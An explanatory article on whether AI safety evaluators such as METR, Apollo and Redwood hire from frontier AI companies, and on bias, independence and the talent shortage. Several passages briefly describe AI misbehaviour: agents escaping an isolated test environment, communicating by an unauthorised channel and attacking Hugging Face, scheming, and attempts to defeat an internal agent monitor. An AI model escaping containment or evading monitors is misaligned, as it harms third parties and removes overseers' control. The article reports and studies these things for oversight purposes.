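# Hiring from frontier AI companies and bias in AI safety organisations

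## What these organisations do and what hiring from AI companies means

A few organisations study whether advanced AI systems could act on their own in ways that people cannot stop. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. The organisations test these companies' models and report how dangerous the models appear to be. The best documented organisation is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

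Few people have the skills for this work, and people often assume that most of those who do it come from the companies whose models they examine. A former employee might go easy on old colleagues, or might have left in alarm and judge them too harshly. How justified this worry is depends on who these organisations employ and on what counts as hiring from an AI company.

### Loss of control and autonomous capability

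Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. A chatbot that insults customers acts against its developer's intentions, but this isn't loss of control because the developer can take it offline. METR has a much larger failure in mind, in which systems "broadly more capable than us" pursue goals that conflict with human interests. This could happen without anyone wanting it. METR argues that decision-makers might not notice the danger, or might notice it and fail to coordinate, and that events could then move too fast for a response.

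To escape human control, an AI system needs some autonomous capability, meaning the ability to do things without a person carrying out each step. Evaluators study this in "agents", which are language models running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a command on a server, ordinary software executes it, and the model receives the result and proposes the next action. According to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, METR's tests cover long and complex tasks, software development and research, the exploitation of security holes, the acquisition of resources, self-replication and behaviour that could undermine the tests themselves.

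METR was first called ARC Evals, and under that name it concentrated on "autonomous replication", the ability of an AI to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Researchers gave a model one task from that chain, such as installing the best available open-source language model on a server, and told it which tools it could use. They checked each action the model proposed, letting it run if it was safe and legal and simulating the outcome if it could do harm. For example, the model's emails went to a team member, who wrote the replies, instead of to the addressee. Afterwards the team looked for where the model got stuck and adjusted the instructions slightly to see whether it would get further.

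The public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps, though ARC Evals warned that its tests were not yet robust. That result is long out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to message one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, over multiple days. Hundreds of agents eventually joined in, according to Business Standard. The incident met only half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted against human intentions but OpenAI was able to contain them afterwards.

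### The main organisations

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022. It started as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by the researcher Paul Christiano, and worked largely apart from ARC's other projects. In September 2023 the team announced it would become independent, and it took its present name that December. Donors provide most of its income. METR states it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use free access to the companies' models, including a significant quantity of free tokens, the units by which the companies bill use.

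Apollo Research, active since 2023, specialises in "scheming", its word for AI systems covertly pursuing goals that conflict with their developers' aims. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and, according to its *About Apollo*, ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit US company that commits itself to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) cited growing market demand for its work as a reason for the change and said it was setting up a separate product team. Its first product monitors AI agents.

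Redwood Research is a nonprofit best known for "AI control", the study of safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to get round them. It also advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*.

The other two bodies belong to governments. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. It also donates to METR and partners with it, and it worked with Redwood on a sketch of a "safety case", a structured argument that a model could not subvert the measures meant to contain it. Because of these ties, agreement among METR, Redwood and the Institute may not be independent confirmation.

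The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although NIST still uses the older abbreviation for some of its work. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

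CAISI's remit differs from METR's. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and is also tasked with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That second task would give CAISI a stake in the industry's success even if none of its staff had ever worked for an AI company. CAISI may also be moving closer to the centre of political power. The administration plans to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by The Information based on an unnamed official.

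### What a third-party evaluator produces

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety claims from outside the company. METR, one such evaluator, is best known for measuring time horizons. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled humans. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. METR first found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months over six years. In a January 2026 revision, it estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was a little over four months.

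Evaluators also write risk assessments and investigate incidents. In 2026 METR published an assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered, among other things, whether agents could run in ways their developers never intended. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist examined how the agents had behaved and published a joint report.

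All of this involves judgement. When a model fails a task, somebody has to decide whether it lacks the ability or the test was poorly designed, and how many more attempts to make before concluding that the model can't do it. Somebody also has to choose the tasks and word the conclusion. It therefore matters much more who does this work than it would if the work were mechanical.

Evaluating a model does not necessarily mean auditing it. In its 2024 statement *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that people should not regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally committed to considering its results before release. With GPT-4, the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the test) and never saw the final version. These limits came from the terms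 of access, so a team made up entirely of people from outside the industry would have faced them too.

One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside an AI company with access close to that of employees. Apollo Research argued for this in September 2026, saying that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR and Redwood have piloted a form of high access, in which one employee from each spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. A drawback of embedding is that staff spend their days among the people whose work they assess.

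### The early-adopter problem

Where an evaluator's staff worked before is only one way in which they may differ from other competent judges. Another is when they came to take the technology seriously. Here an older body of research helps. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) the sociologist Everett Rogers drew on more than 500 studies of how new things spread, from hybrid corn to medicines, and sorted people by how early they took them up. The usual shares, which *US and UK Consumer Adoption of Cultivated Meat* repeats for a market study of its own, are:

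| Category | Share of adopters | Position on the bell curve of adoption times |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | more than two standard deviations before the average |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | between two and one standard deviations before |
| Early majority | 34% | from one standard deviation before up to the average |
| Late majority | 34% | from the average to one standard deviation after |
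| Laggards | 16% | more than one standard deviation after |

Rogers derived the percentages by assuming that adoption times form a bell curve and cutting it at fixed distances from the mean, not by surveying people. Marketing Dictionary's *Adopter Categories* notes wide disagreement about the real proportions. The percentages include only people who eventually adopt an innovation, not those who consider it and never take it up.

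Suppose a town council wants advice on whether electric bicycles are dangerous, in the year they first go on sale. The only residents who know how the batteries behave, or how the brakes hold on a wet hill, are the dozen who bought one at once, so they are the obvious panel. But they had also decided, before there was much evidence either way, that electric bicycles were going to matter. A neighbour who thought the bicycles were a fad is not on the panel, although she may judge road dangers just as well. The panel may well get the answer right, but the council cannot count the members' agreement that electric bicycles are important as twelve separate opinions, because they were more or less selected for holding that opinion.

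The early-adopter problem is a selection effect, a distortion that arises from how people or data came to be in a sample. When a new technology's risks are studied, the people first available for the work are those who were first convinced of the technology's power, so they are not a representative sample of competent judges.

The AI organisations are open about their starting assumptions. METR expects AI to eventually be able to do most of what humans can do. Redwood considers it very plausible that this will happen within years or decades, and Apollo says it identified scheming as a serious risk early and built its research around it. People who find these views far-fetched are unlikely to apply for jobs there. That does not make the views wrong, and the Hugging Face attack has made parts of them look much less far-fetched.

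"Early-adopter problem" is a description, not a standard term in risk research. Medicine has a related term, "early adopter bias", which Medical Algorithms' *Early adopter bias* describes as a selection bias in trials of new technology. Patients who seek out the technology tend to be richer and better educated, and they tend to do better anyway, so it looks more effective than it later proves in the general population. In AI safety, the early adopters are the people conducting the research rather than its subjects.

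There is some evidence that early users of AI think differently about it. *The technology acceptance model and adopter type analysis* sorted survey respondents into four clusters, and the one that matched Rogers's early adopters (218 people, 22% of the sample) used AI most often and rated its usefulness highest. Whether they used it because they found it useful or the reverse doesn't matter for a selection effect. But this is modest support at best. The cluster consisted mostly of students, and a safety researcher can be convinced that a technology is powerful without liking it. The ratings also concern AI's usefulness rather than its danger.

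### Four kinds of recruit

"Hiring from AI companies" can mean several things. Much of the confusion comes from the companies' partial overlap with the AI safety community, the network of researchers, funders and training programmes that formed around catastrophic risk from AI. Many of its members have never worked at an AI company, but some have. The table gives invented examples of four kinds of recruit.

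| Recruit | Worked at a frontier AI company? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire from a company | Yes, until the move | An engineer who resigns from Anthropic to join an evaluator |
| Former company staff | Yes, with other work since | A researcher who left Google DeepMind and then taught for three years |
| Community member | No | A graduate of an AI safety training programme |
| Outsider to both | No | A statistician from drug trials, or an air accident investigator |

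These categories can overlap or be unclear. A direct hire may also have belonged to the AI safety community for a decade, and an internship at OpenAI may or may not count as having worked there. How recently someone left a company also matters. Barnes came directly from OpenAI when she left in 2022 to start what became METR, but someone who joined her from OpenAI today would have far more recent ties to the company.

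These distinctions change what a complaint means. An evaluator could refuse to hire anyone who had ever worked at an AI company, fill every post from the AI safety community and still have the whole early-adopter problem. Outsiders may not be neutral either. The statistician may own shares in a chipmaker, or may have told her colleagues for years that AI is mostly hype and not want to take it back.

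### Bias, conflicts of interest and independence

Bias is systematic error in findings. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, repeated weighing does not correct the error, because every reading is off in the same direction. An evaluator's findings could be biased towards reassurance or alarm.

A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that could sway someone's professional judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator who still owns shares in OpenAI has one when she assesses an OpenAI model, even if her report is accurate. Bias without a conflict of interest is easier to overlook. A team with no stake in any company can produce biased findings because its members share a mistaken assumption.

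Organisations mostly write rules about conflicts of interest because they can ask about shareholdings before the work begins, whereas bias shows up only when somebody compares the findings with a better measurement or with what later happened. METR, for instance, commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. Such a policy doesn't address an assumption that everyone on the staff sincerely holds and has no financial reason to hold.

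Financial auditors also distinguish independence in fact, which means being free of improper influence, from independence in appearance, which means looking free of it to a reasonable outsider. The same distinction applies to AI evaluators, both individuals and organisations. An evaluator who left an AI company last year, sold every share and has no wish to go back may be independent in fact but not in appearance. A professor with an undisclosed consulting contract appears independent until someone finds the contract. METR's free tokens may not affect its findings, but an outsider who learns that they come from the companies METR assesses has a fair reason to ask whether they do.

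## Where their staff come from

In an online discussion in 2026, Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, estimated that only two or three of its current employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before they joined. The argument, which wasn't about bias, was over whether METR had drained experienced people from other AI safety projects. Barnes said she kept track of this when hiring because she didn't want to pull anyone away from good work elsewhere. Another participant thought her estimate was much too low. This commenter recognised about half the names on METR's staff page as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and listed fourteen of them.

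The commenter who disagreed with Barnes gave a short career history for each name, which helps to test the idea that evaluators hire mainly from AI companies. Neither Barnes nor the commenter set out to count former employees of those companies.

### Two counts of the same people

Four of the fourteen had worked for philanthropic funders, such as Open Philanthropy, which pays for a lot of AI safety research. Three had studied or interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Three had spent time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, both of which worked on catastrophic risk from AI long before today's models existed. Two had been active in student groups at Harvard and Stanford. Only Barnes and METR's president, Chris Painter, had been at OpenAI.

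Barnes replied name by name. By her account, six of the fourteen had never held a full-time post in AI safety. One had joined METR straight from an undergraduate degree, and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Three more had done work that she didn't regard as technical. She was unsure about Thomas Kwa, who says he worked on a team at MIRI and then on various projects in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That left four, including Barnes herself and a former grantmaker she was willing to count, and she added a fifth whom the commenter had missed. She also admitted that her first wording, before she narrowed it to full-time technical roles, had been an overstatement.

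Both counts can be right, because Barnes counted previous jobs of one sort while the commenter counted years spent in a social and professional community. Someone who made AI safety grants and had helped to run a student group would be in the commenter's count but not in Barnes's. Some participants also thought that organisers and communicators were scarcer than technical researchers, so they saw METR's hiring as a greater loss. Barnes had counted technical people because most of METR's jobs are technical, and she did not claim that they mattered far more.

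The commenter's measure is better for the early-adopter problem because it is closer to measuring when people were convinced than who employed them. A student who organised an AI safety group at 20 may be a clearer example of an early adopter than an engineer who joined OpenAI because the work was interesting.

The list gives little support to the idea that METR hires mainly from AI companies. Barnes does have substantial experience at them. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, and at OpenAI she checked code-writing models for misalignment before release, which is close to what METR now does from outside the companies. Painter has little such experience. The commenter had found a 2019 OpenAI project on his LinkedIn profile, but Barnes described it as part-time contracting with her. METR's *Chris Painter* omits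 OpenAI and mentions a fellowship at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and earlier work on machine learning for medicine and biotechnology.

The commenter, however, listed only people whom a long-standing member of the AI safety community would recognise. The list would leave out engineers who had spent five years at Google DeepMind and had no involvement in that community, however many of them METR employed. The fourteen names are therefore good evidence that METR has many community members, but weak evidence that it has few people from the companies.

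### METR's technical staff in November 2026

Press reports don't settle the matter either. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), METR's team includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is correct, but it doesn't show how many there are.

A better test is to sort the staff by background. On 22 November 2026 METR listed 27 technical staff, not counting its operations and policy teams. Public biographies and what Barnes and the commenter wrote give a background for nine of them. The table sorts these nine into the four kinds of recruit and counts the other 18 as unknown.

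| Kind of recruit | Technical staff | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire from a company | 2 | Safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Former company staff | 0 | None identified |
| Community member | 5 | Redwood Research, a funder, institutes that study long-term risk, other technical safety work |
| Outsider to both | 2 | A software company and the UK's National Archives |
| Unknown | 18 | No background established |

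The two direct hires are Joe Benton, who worked on alignment at Anthropic according to MATS's *Joe Benton*, and Josh Engels, who worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. Both profiles still list the company as the current employer, which suggests that they moved recently and did nothing else in between. MATS trains AI safety researchers, so the two belong to the AI safety community as well as to the companies. Neither came from a team that mainly worked on making models more capable or selling them.

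The five community members include Ryan Greenblatt and Megan Kinniment, who leads METR's work on benchmarks. Greenblatt joined Redwood in December 2021, according to Redwood Research's *Member of Technical Staff*. Kinniment studied physics and then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute, according to METR's *Megan Kinniment*. The career histories of all five include no AI companies.

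The outsiders have more varied histories. One spent seven years at percipient.ai and now maintains the systems that METR's researchers use, according to METR's *Paarth Shah*. The other studied Human Sciences at Oxford and modelled legislation data at the National Archives, and now runs evaluations and maintains the tools for them, according to METR's *Pip Arnott*. Both work largely on the tools and systems used for testing. If that is true of outsiders generally, which two biographies can't establish, a headcount overstates their influence, because other people would mostly choose which dangers to test for and word the conclusions.

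At least two of the technical staff came from AI companies, but the backgrounds of 18 others are unknown. It is possible that a majority came from AI companies, which would require at least 12 of those 18 to have done so. The two-in-nine share among people with known backgrounds can't be applied to the whole team, because some people leave a longer public trail than others and the nine are therefore not a random sample. Among those nine, community members outnumber company recruits by more than two to one.

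Short official biographies also make it hard to tell outsiders from community members, and what they omit makes a team look more diverse than it is. METR's *Joel Becker* gives his background as academic economics, which would make him an outsider. But the commenter described him as a grantmaker in AI safety for two years before METR, and Barnes disputed only whether that work had been close to full-time. METR's *Lucas Sato* mentions research on the inner workings of language models without naming an employer. The Org's *Lucas Sato*, an entry in a directory of company staff, connects that research with Redwood.

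The list may not cover the whole team. It omits Neev Parikh, who came from the payments company Stripe, according to METR's *Neev Parikh*, and who co-wrote a September 2026 research note in METR's *Notes*. It also omits Mischa Spiegelmock, a software engineer who co-founded two companies, according to METR's *Mischa Spiegelmock*. Based on those biographies, both would count as outsiders. Two days after the count, METR's page showed 25 technical staff, without Benton and one other person, though that doesn't necessarily mean either had left. With numbers this small, adding or removing one name can halve or double the share of company recruits.

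### From the founders to the newest hires

People from OpenAI were prominent at METR from the start. Paul Christiano, who led its parent organisation, had run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Barnes, who led the evaluations project, had also worked at OpenAI. An old METR job advertisement, *Engineering Lead*, names the research lead as Daniel Ziegler, who had worked on core infrastructure for GPT-3 at OpenAI. These three directed the early work and had more say than anyone else over what the project would test and whom it would hire, so a headcount that gives each of them the same weight as a new graduate understates their influence.

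People who joined later came from a wider range of places, but the newest hires have partly reversed that. Benton, Engels and Greenblatt, who were not on the commenter's list, had all done technical AI safety work before joining METR. Including the person Barnes called the clearest example of such a hire, at least four people on the November list have that background. Her estimate of two or three was fair when she gave it, on her narrow definition, but it is now out of date.

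Greenblatt is also one of the links between METR and Redwood. In June 2026 he still called himself Redwood's chief scientist in his forum profile, *ryan_greenblatt*, and by November he was on METR's staff page. He may have moved, or he may hold both posts.

METR also has sources of staff other than AI companies. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR told its donors that it had hired researchers from top doctoral programmes, given full-time jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors, and taken on operations and policy staff, including an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of a nonprofit. The description names no AI company, but it gives only a few lines of examples, so METR may also have hired from AI companies in those months. New doctoral graduates are especially hard to classify, because some will have spent years in AI safety student groups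 and others will have come to the subject only when METR offered them a job.

### A community that predates the evaluators

Sociologists and other researchers had described this overlap before most of these hires. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", a network whose members share convictions and ways of producing knowledge. Its foundations included effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. The researchers studied how the community formed and maintained itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

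They also found that members had spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. This helps to explain why it is often hard to say whether someone came from a company or from the community. A researcher might read the forums as a student, take career advice from an organisation in the movement, join a safety team at OpenAI and later move to METR. Her biography would show that she came from OpenAI, although the beliefs that led her there and to METR came earlier.

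This study is now mainly useful as history, because it examined a culture without counting the staff of particular organisations and came out before the hiring of 2026. There appears to be no systematic census of who works at each evaluator, where they worked before and when they left. The fourteen names, Barnes's estimate and the sorting of METR's staff page are substitutes for one. A proper census would need to ask the staff themselves, because a web page can't show when somebody first became worried about AI.

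### Government institutes, Apollo and Redwood

CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, had a fairly mixed leadership when it began as the AI Safety Institute. In April 2024, the Commerce Department added five people to the leadership team. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reported that two were government officials and two came from universities, one of them a political scientist. The fifth was Christiano, who became head of AI safety and was the only one of the five with a stated past at an AI company. The institute had thus given its most directly relevant technical post to someone from both the companies and the community. The president and the institute's remit have since changed, so that team is not a guide to CAISI today.

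In Britain, company experience was more common among the technical leaders. By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. These two posts are weak evidence about the staff as a whole, because the institute is large and employs many civil servants. But they show that evaluators who work for a government can still have ties to the companies through past jobs.

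There is less evidence about Apollo and Redwood. A participant in the 2026 discussion said that, after the AI companies, METR and Apollo were the most common employers of people from the community. Barnes replied that the UK institute was much larger than either. Nobody in the exchange gave figures. The biography of Greenblatt, a senior employee at Redwood, lists machine learning, alignment, software engineering, mathematics, trading and robotics, but no AI company. One person is too few to describe an organisation, but he fits the pattern at METR, where the community is the largest known source of staff.

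### Movement into the companies

Barnes thought the discussion had blamed the wrong organisation. She argued that Anthropic, if any organisation, had absorbed the community's experienced researchers. From memory, she named 30 people there who had previously worked on technical AI safety, compared with the two or three she counted at METR. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of the 30, and thought there were probably as many again whom she was unsure of or who fitted the description less well.

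By her account, 21 of the 30 people on her list had spent years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked on safety in universities or nonprofits. Most had therefore moved from one AI company to another. This matches the wider market for AI researchers, where companies hire from "the same small pool", as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* put it in August 2026. Only some of Anthropic's hires came from independent organisations, although nine experienced researchers would be a great many for an organisation of METR's size.

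At least two of the 21 had worked at METR in between. They were Ziegler, the early research lead, and William Saunders, who had been on OpenAI's alignment team before he joined METR's technical staff, according to METR's *William Saunders*. Both are now at Anthropic, according to Barnes. Their careers are examples of a revolving door, the movement of staff in either direction between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. Benton has gone the opposite way, from Anthropic to METR.

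Funders lose people to the companies too. In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving the funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He had never been an evaluator, but METR had recruited from Open Philanthropy, so a grantmaker who goes to Anthropic is one fewer candidate for safety organisations outside the companies.

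In 2026 the companies also recruited well beyond computer science. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, listed recent moves. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. Two philosophers, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin, had gone to Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Celia Ford, who wrote that part of the issue, attributed the appeal to pay and the chance to see the technology from inside. She argued that every expert the industry hires is lost to nonprofit and public research.

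"Lost" is too strong a word for some of them. People do leave the companies, as Benton and Engels did, and Ford herself notes that employees of the leading companies criticise their employers with surprising openness. It's also doubtful whether many of these economists and philosophers would otherwise have worked for an evaluator. But an evaluator trying to recruit beyond engineers and the AI safety community might want people like them, and the companies hired them first.

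Hiring the experts who are now going to AI companies might not have solved the early-adopter problem. Ford describes these experts as "AGI-pilled", slang for people already convinced that AI will match human abilities in every area. An economist who accepted this before most of her colleagues is still an early adopter, even though she trained in another field. Recruiting from more disciplines would bring in different methods, but an evaluator that wanted people who had started out unconvinced would have to look for them separately.

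## Why they recruit from AI companies, and whether they must

METR offers salaries close to those at the companies it competes with, but it still can't hire as many people as it wants. In job advertisements from March, METR (2026) offered researchers a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 and was open to paying much more for exceptional ones. Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that pay was similar to the companies' but came without equity, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider report. Shares in a fast-growing AI company can be worth more than the salary, so the gap between the two offers is larger than base pay suggests.

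### A shortage of people rather than money

Until recently METR was short of money too. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was asking donors for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in the coming year. By 14 August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That would cover 35 salaries at the top of the researchers' range for about four years, although the money also has to fund METR's projects.

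The organisation had roughly 35 staff that summer, up from 30 in April, when The Indian Express profiled it in *How do you measure an AI boom?* Barnes told Business Insider that she would ideally make the team many times larger, and that a shortage of talent, not funding, was the limit. Her colleague Neev Parikh said the shortage restricted which questions they could study, especially about how models reason internally. 金融界 reported that he would be happy to see the field grow tenfold.

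METR's view on this is obvious, but it hasn't published how many posts it failed to fill or how many applicants it turned down. People elsewhere describe the same problem. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) looked at proposals for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would audit AI companies under the law. A Massachusetts bill would require a yearly compliance audit of each company and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin concluded that there aren't enough people with the right skills to staff such a system. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of these skills, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one".

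Closer access also takes up more staff time. Irwin reports that six METR staff, about a sixth of its summer headcount, were due to receive employee-like access under an arrangement announced in October. Apollo Research is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months, whereas an evaluator used to spend a few weeks testing a finished model.

### What a company recruit brings

Some of what evaluators need to know has never been published. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the hardware used to train it. Engineers also mostly learn the practical tricks of training and testing such models from colleagues. This matters for "elicitation", which means drawing out everything a model can do. Suppose a model fails to repair a large program. An engineer who has trained similar models may recognise that it stopped early because its training had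 rewarded short answers, and know what to change before trying again. A tester without that experience may report that the model is less capable than it is.

Former employees take their skills with them but have no right to pass on trade secrets, and their knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in 2022 learned on models that are now several generations old. The most useful recruits are therefore those who left most recently, who also have the freshest ties to their old employer.

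A related skill is judging a company's internal evidence. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). One claim Apollo will check is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards. An engineer who has run training knows which records it produces, so she can notice when one is missing and ask for it. A newcomer is more likely to review only what the company hands over.

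The terms of Apollo's agreement make this skill more valuable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo depends less on that confirmation if its staff can work out the answer from code and data. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* pointed out that auditors typically saw only a model's public interface and rarely its code or training data, so most have had little use for such staff so far. Closer access, which evaluators have asked for in order to be more independent, therefore gives them a stronger reason to hire from the companies.

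Trust also matters, because companies mostly choose which outsiders to let in, and they worry about leaks. A security team may be more comfortable with an evaluator whose staff have handled similar secrets and have a reputation in the industry to lose. METR's advertisements describe its people as reliable partners who take care with confidential information, and by early 2026 it had published an account of how it protects such material, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

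But hiring former employees is only one way to earn a company's trust. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A consultancy whose staff never worked at an AI company can still have a larger stake in pleasing one than a nonprofit staffed largely by former employees.

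Recruitment through acquaintances is harder to document, and there appear to be no figures on how many of METR's recruits came through a personal recommendation. METR shares a Berkeley building with other AI safety groups, and its technical staff are expected there three to five days a week. People who work in the same building hear early when a good engineer is unhappy at Anthropic, and relying on a colleague's recommendation takes much less work than assessing a stranger. METR has safeguards against hiring only friends of friends. It advertises openly, and according to METR's *Careers* it uses coding tests, take-home tasks and a work trial of about two days. These let strangers prove their ability, but only if they have heard of METR and thought of applying.

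Finally, some people leave the companies because they are worried about safety, and an evaluator is an obvious place for them to go. Barnes decided while at OpenAI that the field needed an organisation that could judge AI progress independently. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on standards for audits. People like them may accept a job without shares because they care more about its purpose.

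The number who might follow is uncertain. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be advancing faster than people could control it, 金融界 reported. There were nearly 40 times as many signatories as METR has staff, but signing a letter is a much smaller step than resigning. Painter thought more company employees might join METR if there were a clear system of regulation. If he is right, laws meant to strengthen oversight would also increase the share of overseers who come from the industry.

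### The argument that they have no choice

These reasons can make hiring from AI companies look unavoidable. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Evaluating the most advanced models takes experience of building them or working on them closely.
2. Only frontier AI companies can provide that experience.
3. The field of evaluation is too small to train its own people.
4. Evaluators must therefore hire from the companies.

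Evaluators' tasks differ in how much frontier experience they take. The table lists some of them. Its last column is a judgement about what each task involves, as nobody seems to have measured it.

| Task | Main skills | Value of experience at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether training rewarded a model for evading safeguards | Training large models | Close to essential |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in a test | Prompting, building tools, further training | High, but people can practise on public models |
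| Investigating an incident | Reading transcripts, interviewing, forensics | Moderate |
| Checking whether a company followed its safety policy | Auditing, law | Moderate, mainly for knowing which records to request |
| Keeping thousands of test environments running | Cloud engineering | Low |
| Protecting confidential material | Computer security | Low |
| Measuring how AI tools change programmers' speed | Trial design, statistics | Low |
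| Estimating how AI affects research across the economy | Surveys, economics | Low |

METR's job requirements are consistent with this. An engineer hired to run its cloud systems, at up to $428,581 a year, needs at least eight years of experience with cloud infrastructure, while familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" is only an extra. In an older advertisement for an engineering lead, METR listed even machine learning experience as an extra. The researcher post comes closest to requiring a past at an AI company, because applicants should know how frontier machine learning research tends to succeed and fail, but METR doesn't ask where they learned it. METR also says it is mainly hiring people to run and improve its evaluations, which takes more software engineering than research science.

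Some of METR's most informative work drew little on inside knowledge of the companies. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them faster, according to METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025). The tools dated from early 2025, so the figure no longer describes current ones. The experiment's design, which would be familiar to a medical statistician, revealed the gap between what the programmers believed and how long they took.

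There are also signs that evaluators lack these other skills. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticised METR for basing its time horizons on a very small, biased sample of human testers drawn from its staff's peers. Because the testers' speed sets the length of each task, an unrepresentative group could shift the results for every model. A sampling specialist would have seen this risk without knowing anything about how OpenAI trains its models, although she too might have failed to find enough skilled programmers willing to spend many hours on test tasks.

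Evaluation has a wider measurement problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluations, said that moving from a single model to a system of several agents adds many more sources of variation to the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in the same piece that it was very difficult to know whether results held outside the settings in which researchers had tested a model. More former company engineers might help, but psychologists and medical researchers have worked for decades on whether test results carry over to ordinary life.

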